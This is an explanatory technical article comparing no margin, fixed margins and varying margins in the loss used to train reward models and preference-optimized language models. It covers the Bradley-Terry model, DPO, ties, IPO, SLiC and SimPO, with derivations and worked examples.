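# No margin, a fixed margin or varying margins in reward model training for language models

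## How reward models learn from comparisons, and where a margin enters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on comparisons, in which an annotator, or sometimes another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. After training, the reward model can score responses that nobody has read, and developers use those scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits it with the success of ChatGPT.

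A margin is a number that some developers subtract from the difference between the two responses' scores during this training, so that the loss is low only when the better response scores clearly higher. Some developers use no margin, some use the same margin for every comparison, and some use a larger margin for stronger preferences. Researchers disagree about whether a margin helps.

### Preference pairs, reward models and policies

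A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. The prompt might be "How long should I boil an egg?" One response might give times for a soft and a hard yolk, and the other might say that it depends on taste. An annotator who picks the first response produces one pair.

Developers often collect several pairs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs. Such labels are generally noisy, and the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

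The reward model usually begins as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text, normally taken at the last token, into a single score.

The language model that they then train with those scores is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Unchecked, this would drive the policy towards text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The policy is trained to maximize the average of

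r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score, π(y|x) the probability of the response under the policy, π_ref(y|x) its probability under the reference model, and β the weight of the penalty.

This objective has a known exact solution, given in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Its odds of writing response A rather than response B are therefore the reference model's odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β = 1, a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a difference of 3 multiplies them by about 20. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows why the size of a score difference matters as well as its sign.

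### The Bradley-Terry model and the no-margin loss

To learn scores from choices, developers need an assumption that connects the two. Nearly all of them take it from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and divides top and bottom by e^r(A), the formula becomes

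P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.27 at −1, 0.50 at 0, 0.73 at 1 and 0.95 at 3.

The training loss comes from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the network's weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Write Δ for the reward gap, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(Δ). Across a dataset these probabilities multiply, a logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximization into a minimization. Each pair therefore contributes

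−log σ(Δ)

to the total. This is the no-margin loss, and InstructGPT's reward model used it. It equals 0.69 when the two responses tie, falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the loss, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. So if an answer about eggs scores 4 and an answer about tax law scores 2, the higher score does not show that the first answer is better. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal policy. Because shifting the scores does not change the loss, the InstructGPT researchers shifted theirs so that responses written by labelers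 averaged zero.

The unit of the scores is a convention. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a more general version of the model, in which annotators' impressions of a response equal its true reward plus random noise, and the amount of noise varies from prompt to prompt. Choice probabilities then depend only on the ratio of the reward gap to the noise, so doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. The standard model sets the noise to 1 for every prompt, so a gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring response. A margin has the same unit, so a margin of 1 corresponds to the same odds.

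### Subtracting a margin

The general loss is

−log σ(Δ − m)

where m is the margin. The idea is older than language models. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, connect it to classifiers such as the support vector machine, which places its decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. (Papers on reward models also use "margin" for the reward gap itself, which invites confusion. The gap is something the network produces, and m is something the developer supplies.)

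Setting m = 0 for every pair gives the no-margin loss. Setting the same positive m for every pair gives the fixed-margin loss, and one of the methods Chittepu and colleagues compare uses m = 1. Setting m separately for each pair, with larger values for stronger preferences, gives the varying-margin loss, and many papers call this kind of margin adaptive. In Lambert's example, the chosen response scored 5 out of 5 and the rejected one scored 2, so m = 3. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports a 13-billion-parameter reward model that also used the difference between the two annotated scores as its margin.

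A margin affects training by changing the slope of the loss. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss, and the slope determines how much each pair contributes to a step. Since the derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), the slope of the general loss with respect to Δ is −σ(m − Δ). The size of this slope, σ(m − Δ), is the push on the gap. It lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more strongly training pushes to widen that pair's gap.

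| Reward gap Δ | Push with m = 0 | Push with m = 1 | Push with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

When the chosen response already leads by 2, training without a margin pushes the two scores apart only weakly. A margin of 3 makes that push six times as strong, equal to the push that a margin of 1 gives a tied pair. When the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round by 2, the margin hardly matters because the push is already close to its maximum. A margin adds the most push when the gap is half the margin, so most of the extra push goes to pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly, but by less than the margin.

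A margin of 3 does not guarantee a gap of 3. Khorasani and colleagues describe such terms as soft penalties rather than hard constraints, and the push to widen the gap never drops to zero at any finite gap. The no-margin loss also has no natural stopping point for a pair with a single label. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that a model that fits one certain outcome per pair could in principle widen the gap without limit. This does not happen in practice, partly because all pairs share one set of weights, so widening one gap moves many others, and partly because labels on similar pairs conflict. Training is also short, and Lambert gives a single pass through the data as the most common choice. A margin therefore changes how the push is distributed among the pairs before training ends. A constant m raises the push by the same amount on all pairs with the same gap,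 whereas a varying m shifts the push towards pairs with strong preferences.

### Preference strength and agreement rate

A "stronger" preference can mean one with greater preference strength, which is how much better the chosen response is, or one with a higher agreement rate, which is the share of annotators who prefer a given response in the pair.

High agreement and strong preferences can occur separately. If two neighbouring shops sell the same bottle of milk and one charges a penny less, almost every passer-by will choose the cheaper bottle, but almost nobody would mind having the other, so agreement is high and the preference is weak. If half the guests at a dinner party want coriander in the soup, the other half don't, and each half would refuse the other's version, the preferences are strong but the agreement rate is 50%.

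Both cases arise with language models. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two improvements to a response. One removes an obvious spelling mistake and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with correct information. Each would win close to 100% of the votes, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both the same importance. The reverse case appears in real annotations. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair, and identifies the pairs whose annotators disagreed about the better response even though at least some of them held more than a slight preference.

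The Bradley-Terry model does not separate how strongly people prefer a response from how often they agree on it. It treats σ(Δ) as a choice probability, so if 73 of 100 annotators prefer a response, the matching gap is 1, and if 95 do, it is about 3. The gap can still be read as strength if disagreement comes only from random error of a similar size everywhere, because annotators then choose the better response more often when the true difference is larger. In the milk example, the error is not of similar size. The comparison is so easy that there is almost no error, so Khorasani and colleagues' ratio of gap to noise is large even though the difference is tiny. In the coriander example, the disagreement is not random error. The guests vote differently because their tastes differ, and more care would not make them agree.

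Most preference datasets do not show how often annotators agree because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they typically hold one comparison per pair. A single vote cannot distinguish a response that would win 55 votes in 100 from one that would win 99. With repeated votes, the no-margin loss can recover that share. With only one vote per pair, a developer who wants the margin to follow preference strength needs another measure of strength, such as grades from annotators. Where several annotators judged each pair, Kaufmann and colleagues also use agreement as a proxy for strength, but they warn that such signals are often noisy and confounded.

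### Margins without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the best policy, as β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so β times the log-probability ratio serves as an implicit reward. Δ is then the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and −log σ(Δ − m) applies unchanged with m at zero, constant or varying. Chittepu and colleagues train ordinary DPO, DPO with a margin of 1, and DPO with margins taken from annotated scores. Because the gap Δ includes β, a gap of 1 at β = 0.1 requires the two log-probability ratios to differ by 10. A margin in DPO also acts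 on the policy directly, whereas a margin in a reward model affects the policy only through the scores, so results from one setting do not automatically carry over to the other.

### What is in dispute

Lambert reports that developers who have graded judgments of preference strength mostly reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected", and that the margin has not become standard. Meta proposed a varying margin for its Llama 2 models but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

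Chittepu and colleagues object that a loss with no margin or a constant margin ignores differences in preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that sees only which response won can always find the most preferred model, whatever its loss. Their result is about a limit of the data and does not single out the margin as the remedy. A developer could, for example, use preference strength to give strong preferences more weight in the no-margin loss.

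Part of the dispute over margins is how much information is lost when a spelling correction and a medical correction count as equal wins, and whether people can grade the difference consistently enough for the grades to be useful in training. The rest is whether margins improve results. Reward models trained with margins would have to rank unseen pairs more accurately and keep that advantage as the data grow, and the policies trained on their scores would have to write better responses.

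## The case for no margin

One reason to leave out the margin is statistical. With m = 0, the loss follows directly from the Bradley-Terry model, an explicit, testable assumption about how people choose. The loss no longer follows from that model once a margin is added. If two responses have equal rewards and m = 1, the loss gives each a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 of being preferred. These probabilities add up to 0.54 instead of 1, and the remaining 0.46 corresponds to no outcome unless annotators can also declare a tie.

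The no-margin loss is also easier to use, because it needs only a record of which response was preferred and has no margin to tune. A developer who wants to turn "slightly better" and "much better" into margins must decide whether to use 0.5 and 1, or 1 and 3, and the grades do not determine which is right.

### From video clips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the loss to train reward models for Atari games and simulated robots before it was used for chatbots. Annotators watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. The reward model scored every step of each clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the difference between the clips' total scores into the probability that an annotator would prefer one to the other. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people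 found comparisons easier to give in some domains. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers likened the learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the same loss.

OpenAI then applied it to language models. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by browsing the web, defines the score so that the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that labelers prefer one to the other. Labelers could record further judgments about each pair, but the researchers trained only on whether an answer was better, worse or equally good, and counted a tie as half a win for each side. InstructGPT's reward model (2022) used the same definition and became the usual reference for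 the loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) cites InstructGPT when it calls this loss the default objective for reward modeling, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes the loss in the standard recipe. The teams behind Llama 3 and Skywork-Reward, a family of openly released reward models, later adopted it too.

Some teams chose the no-margin loss even though they had strength labels. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers used these labels only to drop the pairs with the weakest preferences, and the loss treated all the remaining pairs equally, as plain wins.

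### The gap that repeated votes produce

Equal treatment of labels may seem to imply equal gaps. It does not, as a pair with many votes shows.

Suppose that many annotators compare responses A and B, and that a share p of them prefers A. Write d for A's score minus B's. In every vote for A, the reward gap Δ equals d, and in every vote for B it equals −d. The average loss per vote is therefore

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

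Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means σ(d) = p, or

d = log( p / (1 − p) ).

The second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap d, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is positive everywhere, so the loss has only one minimum. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best gap is 0.20. With 75 votes it is 1.10, and with 95 it is 2.94. Each vote enters the loss in the same way, yet the best gap for the most lopsided pair is almost 15 times that for the closest pair.

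At a gap of d = 1.10, the reward model gives A a 75% chance of winning. Each of the 75 votes for A then pushes the gap up with a force of 0.25, and each of the 25 votes for B pushes it down with a force of 0.75. The total is 18.75 in each direction, so the gap stays at 1.10. With a margin of 1 in every vote, the same votes would balance at a gap of about 1.78. Converting that gap back into a probability would give 86%, although only 75% of the annotators chose A.

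Without a margin, the reward gap between two responses should predict how often people will choose one over the other, and developers can check whether it does. The Anthropic researchers held out 35% of their comparisons for this check, grouped them by reward gap and measured how often the higher-scoring response had won. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the results followed the curve σ(Δ) very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scoring response won somewhat more often than the curve predicted. These results are good evidence that annotators' choices fit the formula on average, but only for responses like those in the training data. The same researchers found significant failures once they trained policies towards much higher scores.

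Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any transformation that preserves the order leads to the same choice of best response. WebGPT's best model, for example, wrote 64 answers to a question and returned the one with the highest score, so widening the gaps between scores without changing their order would not have changed its choice. If only the order matters, a margin can help only by correcting the order of some responses. The argument does not apply to a policy trained with a penalty for moving away from its reference model, because the size of each gap then affects how far the policy moves.

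### What two comparisons imply about a third

The scores also predict win rates for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75% of votes, each result implies a score gap of 1.10, so A's score must be 2.20 higher than C's. That gap gives A odds of 9 to 1 against C, or a win rate of 90%.

The prediction can fail. If annotators compare A with C and A wins only 80% of the time, no three scores can match all three results. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, training with the no-margin loss would produce score gaps that imply win rates of about 70% for A against B and for B against C, and 85% for A against C.

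Even a single ranking produces unequal reward gaps. When a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, as InstructGPT's labelers did with longer lists, the ranking yields three pairs with the same label. But the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the best and worst responses end up furthest apart without anyone having to label that preference as the strongest.

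### When each pair has only one label

Most preference data contain neither repeated votes nor long chains. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which people compare the answers of different language models. The data they cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If each response had its own score that could be adjusted freely, such data would not limit the gap between the two scores in a pair.

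A neural reward model computes all scores with the same weights, so what it learns from one pair also affects its scores for similar pairs. Suppose there are 100 different cooking questions, each with two answers that differ only in that one gives exact times. One annotator judges each pair, and 75 of the 100 choose the answer with times. If the reward model adds the same amount d for exact times everywhere, the total loss is the same as for 100 votes on one pair, and training brings d to 1.10. Suppose that in another 100 pairs one answer insults the user, and 95 annotators choose the polite one. The model then learns to score the polite answer 2.94 higher. It has learned to penalize an insult more than a missing cooking time, even though each pair has only one label.

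Sun and colleagues trace this approach to a 1973 version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a competitor's score is a weighted sum of known features. Sports analysts use such features to estimate the strength of a team that has played few matches. For neural networks, Sun and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the network starts from a fixed numerical representation of the text, that the true reward varies smoothly with that representation, and that training comes close to the best possible fit.

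Their error bound also shows that the method is least reliable for pairs on which annotators nearly all agree. The bound contains the factor 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4 for an evenly split pair and 21 for a pair with 95% agreement. Estimating 57% when the truth is 55% shifts the gap by only 0.08, but estimating 97% when the truth is 95% shifts it by 0.53. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses of fairly similar quality. But many of the preferences that a varying margin is meant to emphasize are among the most lopsided pairs, so the no-margin loss is least precise for the gaps that advocates of varying margins most want to measure correctly.

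Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same mechanism as a limitation. They write that without a separate signal of preference strength, a reward model has to learn strength entirely by generalizing between comparisons. Whether that is enough depends on how many similar pairs the data contain and whether the network treats them as similar.

### Why a correct order does not end the training

The no-margin loss stays above zero even when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Lambert gives it in an equivalent form, log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is close to e^(−Δ) once the gap Δ is large. Each further point of lead then divides both the loss and its gradient by about 2.7, but neither reaches zero. By contrast, a loss such as max(0, −Δ) is zero for every correctly ordered pair.

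The push, σ(−Δ), is also the probability the reward model gives to the rejected response being preferred, so training pushes hardest on choices to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose the model scores one response 2.94 above another. An annotator who prefers the lower-scored response pushes that lead down by 0.95, which cancels the upward pushes of 0.05 each from 19 annotators who prefer the higher-scored one.

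### Conditions for the argument

The gaps settle at meaningful sizes only if judgments on similar pairs vary. If all annotators make the same choice on every pair of some kind, p is 1 and the best gap is unlimited, whether the difference between the responses is small or large. If a language model labels the data and always gives the same verdict on a given pair, repeated votes add no variation, so any variation has to come from differences among similar pairs.

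The noise in people's choices must also have the assumed form. In Sun and colleagues' version of this assumption, each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between the two biases in a pair follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt. A normal distribution would be just as natural, and it leads to a different model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The choice hardly matters for ordinary preferences. If response A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time under the logistic model and 91% under the normal one. The gap is larger for strong preferences. If both rates are 95%, C beats A about once in 360 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 2,000 under the normal one.

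Carelessness has an even larger effect. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the better option is obvious. The highest possible agreement rate is then 95%, and 75 votes in 100 imply a gap of 1.25 instead of the standard model's 1.10. No finite gap corresponds to 95 votes in 100, which imply a gap of 2.94 under the standard model.

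Finally, the agreement rate has to reflect what the developer wants to measure. It suits a developer who wants a policy whose responses win as many head-to-head votes as possible, but not a developer who wants a medical correction to count for more than a spelling correction, since both would win almost every vote.

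## The case for one fixed margin

A fixed margin needs no more data than the no-margin loss, because annotators still mark only the better response. The developer gives up the statistical derivation of the no-margin loss in the hope, based on research on classifiers, that the reward model will better rank pairs it has never seen.

### Why classifiers aim for a lead

A classifier sorts examples into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. If each email is a point in space, a linear classifier draws a flat boundary and labels each point by which side it is on. Many boundaries may label all the training emails correctly, but if a boundary passes very close to a training email, a slightly different new email could fall on the wrong side. A support vector machine chooses the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest training example. If that distance is 2, any new point within 2 of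 a training example gets the same label as that example. Chittepu and colleagues find the same idea in AdaBoost, which combines the votes of many weak classifiers and tends to increase the margin by which the combined vote favors the correct label on the training data.

The same approach applies to ranking responses. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. The reward gap Δ is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features, and the model ranks the pair correctly when Δ is positive. The pair's distance from the boundary is Δ divided by the length of the weight vector.

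Doubling every weight doubles every gap but leaves the distances unchanged, so requiring every gap to be at least 1 does not by itself ensure large distances. A support vector machine therefore chooses the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1, which makes the smallest distance as large as possible.

### When the size of the margin matters

Support vector machines usually express the demand for a lead through the hinge loss,

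max(0, m − Δ),

which is zero once the gap reaches m. With m = 0, a model could reach zero loss by giving every response the same score, so m has to be positive. Its exact value does not matter if the model can scale its scores freely and nothing penalizes large weights. Multiplying all scores and the margin by 3 multiplies the loss by 3, so the best scores for m = 3 are three times the best scores for m = 1 and rank all responses in the same order. The margin only sets the unit. If the developer also penalizes the squared length of the weight vector, tripling m has the same effect on the ranking as tripling that penalty.

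The logistic loss −log σ(Δ − m) has a built-in unit, because a gap of 1 always stands for odds of about 2.7 to 1. Tripling the scores and the margin changes the shape of the loss as well as its scale, making the transition from high to low loss three times as sharp. The choice of m therefore changes the solution even without a penalty on the weights. As m grows large compared with 1, the loss looks more like a hinge with its corner at m.

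### Where the extra push goes

Dividing the push with a margin by the push without one gives

σ(m − Δ) / σ(−Δ) = (1 + e^Δ) / (1 + e^(Δ − m)).

This factor is close to 1 for badly misranked pairs and rises towards e^m for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with a large gap. For m = 1, it is 1.03 at a gap of −3, 1.46 at 0 and 2.51 at 3, and its upper limit is 2.72.

A fixed margin gives correctly ranked pairs a larger share of the gradient. If one pair has a reward gap of −2 and another has a gap of 3, their gradients without a margin have sizes 0.88 and 0.05, a ratio of about 19 to 1. With a margin of 1, the sizes are 0.95 and 0.12, or about 8 to 1. This helps if small leads on training pairs tend to disappear on similar new pairs, but it hurts if the model still has more to learn from the misranked pairs.

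A developer could get part of the effect of a fixed margin by raising the learning rate. At the start of DPO training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every gap is zero and a margin of 1 multiplies every gradient by 1.46. (Common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform factor like this, because they rescale their steps by the recent size of the gradients.) A fair comparison of training with and without a margin therefore has to tune the learning rate separately for each.

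### The gaps that a fixed margin produces

Repeated votes on one pair show how a fixed margin changes the learned scores. As before, a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, and d is A's score minus B's. Each vote for A now pushes d up by σ(m − d), and each vote for B pushes it down by σ(m + d). Training balances when

p · σ(m − d) = (1 − p) · σ(m + d).

With m = 0, the solution is the log odds of the vote. With a margin, substituting u = e^d turns the condition into the quadratic equation (1 − p)u² − (2p − 1)e^m · u − p = 0, and the gap d is the logarithm of its positive root. The figures below come from solving this equation, not from an experiment.

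| Votes for A | Gap with m = 0 | Gap with m = 1 | Gap with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 75 of 100 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 95 of 100 | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

A larger majority still gives a larger gap, but the proportions between the gaps change. A margin of 1 increases the gap for the closest vote by 84% and the gap for the most lopsided vote by only 32%. The largest gap in the table is almost 15 times the smallest without a margin, but only 10.5 times with a margin of 1 and less than 4 times with a margin of 3. When training a policy on these scores, a developer could offset a uniform increase by raising the penalty weight β, but that would not restore the proportions. Training on the scores with m = 1 would give relatively more weight to differences that annotators barely notice.

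As the earlier example of 75 votes in 100 showed, the scores also stop predicting votes directly. A developer can repair this, at least in the ideal case, because rearranging the balance condition recovers the odds of the vote from the gap:

p / (1 − p) = e^d · (e^d + e^m) / (1 + e^(d + m)).

If a fixed margin leaves the order unchanged, it cannot improve the ranking from a reward model that can fit every pair separately from unlimited votes. Real reward models, however, must use one set of weights for all pairs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that classical results justify replacing the count of ranking errors with a smooth loss only when training can choose among all possible scoring functions, not among a restricted class such as the functions a given neural network can represent. The no-margin loss is therefore not guaranteed to produce the fewest ranking errors. A margin could help,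 but these results don't show that it does.

### Ties and the missing probability

As shown earlier, a margin of 1 leaves 0.46 of the probability unassigned when two responses are equally good. But the loss matches part of the likelihood for a model with three outcomes, in which A wins, B wins or they tie. Rao and Kupper proposed such a model in 1967, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains its reasoning. A judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error. If the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α, the judge cannot tell the items apart and declares a tie. The probability that A wins is then σ(d − α), which is the fixed-margin formula with m = α.

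The missing 0.46 is the probability of a tie. It falls as the true difference grows, to 0.38 at a gap of 1 and 0.10 at a gap of 3. The margin therefore reflects how often annotators call equally good responses a tie, which a developer could measure. Chen and colleagues assume this happens half the time, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.10.

Most preference datasets have no ties, because annotators had to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if annotators who cannot tell two responses apart pick one at random. Suppose the true gap and the threshold are both 1. If ties were allowed, annotators would choose A 50% of the time, B 12% and a tie 38%. If ties were not allowed, half of them would go to each response and A would win 69% of the votes. Training with the no-margin loss would then give a gap of 0.80 instead of 1, making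 the preference look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues prove that this shrinkage never exceeds log((e^α + e^−α)/2), which is 0.43 for a threshold of 1.

Their formula leads to the best statistical argument for a fixed margin, although they do not draw it themselves. In their model, the odds of a forced vote are

p / (1 − p) = e^d · (e^d + K) / (1 + K · e^d), with K = (e^α + e^−α)/2.

This is the equation for the fixed-margin loss with K in place of e^m. A fixed margin of log K therefore exactly undoes the shrinkage for both weak and strong preferences. In the example, a margin of 0.43 brings the gap back from 0.80 to 1, while a margin of 1 would raise it too far, to 1.36. If equally good responses would tie half the time, the right margin is 0.51. A margin of 1 is right only if they would tie 68% of the time.

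It is uncertain whether annotators guess that often. Liu and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's comparisons in which a user asks for help with a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. Ten reward models gave the two replies almost the same score on average, and many other pairs were similarly close. Yet when the researchers asked two language models to find ties among more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 found 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 found 3,553 (about 2%). If human annotators can tell replies apart as well as these models can, the threshold is small, and so is the margin it justifies. The researchers had no human-labeled ties to check against.

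Liu and colleagues also tested their own correction, an offset that training recomputes from each pair's current gap. It raised the pairwise accuracy of a very small model from 53% to as much as 60%, and a larger model trained with it won 54% to 56% of its decided comparisons against ordinary DPO. These results do not support a fixed margin, because according to the printed formula, the offset lowers the push on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while a fixed margin raises it.

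The argument also depends on annotators being required to pick a winner. If they could declare ties and the developer then deleted the tied pairs, A would win 81% of the remaining votes in the example. The no-margin loss would give a gap of 1.43, larger than the true gap of 1, and a margin of 1 would increase it to 2.21. Under Davidson's alternative 1970 model of ties, the odds of A winning rather than B do not depend on how common ties are. Deleting the ties leaves those odds unchanged, so the no-margin loss recovers the true gap.

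A developer who has tied pairs can also train on them. Chen and colleagues added a second term to the loss that pulls the gap of a tied pair towards zero, while pairs with a winner keep the fixed margin. For translation, they had a language model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if one side had won, the translations got worse. The variants that modeled ties used the same pairs without that loss of quality. This result supports the three-outcome model as a whole, and the margin is only one of its two parts.

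### A constant gap in SLiC and IPO

Several methods that train a policy directly also contain a constant, but it plays a different role in each. *SLiC-HF* (2023) applies a hinge to the policy's log-probabilities:

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)).

A second term keeps the policy close to its starting point by rewarding it for assigning high probability to a target text. The policy therefore cannot rescale its log-probabilities without a penalty, so δ does more than set the unit of measurement. Developers can use one fixed δ or, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes, let it depend on the difference in score or rank.

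A hinge loss with a constant margin δ discards the size of a majority. Suppose a share p of repeated votes favors A, with p above one half. As A's reward lead over B grows from −δ to δ, the average loss falls, with slope 1 − 2p. Beyond δ, it rises with slope 1 − p. Leaving the second term aside, the best gap is therefore δ whether A wins 55 votes in 100 or 95.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method from 2023, replaces the hinge with a squared error:

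(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios and τ is a setting that the developer chooses. This is a regression towards a constant. The push falls to zero when h reaches 1/(2τ) and reverses if h goes beyond it, so the policy has no reason to widen a gap forever. With repeated votes, the best h is (2p − 1)/(2τ). For a target of 1, that gives 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 for majorities of 55%, 75% and 95%, so IPO preserves differences in agreement but never exceeds its target.

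IPO's target margin is measured relative to the reference model, so it can be too small to reverse that model's ranking of two responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by more than the target, 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss still gives that response the higher probability. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so a rejected response that starts 8 ahead in log-probability is still 3 ahead when the loss reaches zero.

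*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) connects IPO to the logistic loss. Near a gap of zero, any smooth convex loss that falls as the gap grows behaves like a squared error around some target. For the no-margin loss, that target is 2. A margin of m moves it to 1 + e^m, which is 3.72 for m = 1. The no-margin loss therefore already has a constant target for small gaps, and a fixed margin raises it. The ratio of the two targets, 1.86, is also why the margin increases the gap for a 55% majority by 84%.

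### SimPO's test of the target margin

The best-known experiment with a fixed margin comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. Their method trains a policy without a reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, as the reward. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) The loss is

−log σ( β · a − γ ),

where a is the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected response's, and γ is the margin.

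Meng and colleagues justify γ by analogy with classifiers, where a larger margin typically improves generalization when training starts from random weights. Preference training starts from a capable language model, so the analogy could fail. They also mention that statisticians call such a constant a home advantage. In sports, the constant belongs to the home team, which is known before the match, and the two win probabilities add up to 1. SimPO subtracts γ from whichever response won, so its two probabilities don't add up to 1.

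AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers. A SimPO policy built on the base version of Mistral 7B had a win rate of 21.5% with a margin of γ = 1.6 and 16.8% with γ = 0, after a correction for answer length. DPO reached 15.1%, so the margin accounts for most of SimPO's advantage over DPO in this setting. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems, the margin raised the win rate from 11.7% to 16.6%.

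The benefit almost disappeared for Mistral's instruction-tuned version. A margin of γ = 0.3 gave 32.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 30.9% without a margin and 26.8% for DPO, and adding the margin changed the Arena-Hard result by half a point. Averaging over response length mattered more in both settings, since removing it cut the AlpacaEval 2 results to 11.9% and 19.1%. Meng and colleagues also tried six positive values of γ, which gives the margin some advantage when the only alternative is zero.

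A further test varied the margin γ from 0 to 2.4. Pairwise accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising with γ, as classifier theory would suggest, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell, so a margin that improves ranking can worsen the text the policy writes. Larger values of γ also spread the reward gaps more widely and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so a policy can widen the gap by making both responses less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further.

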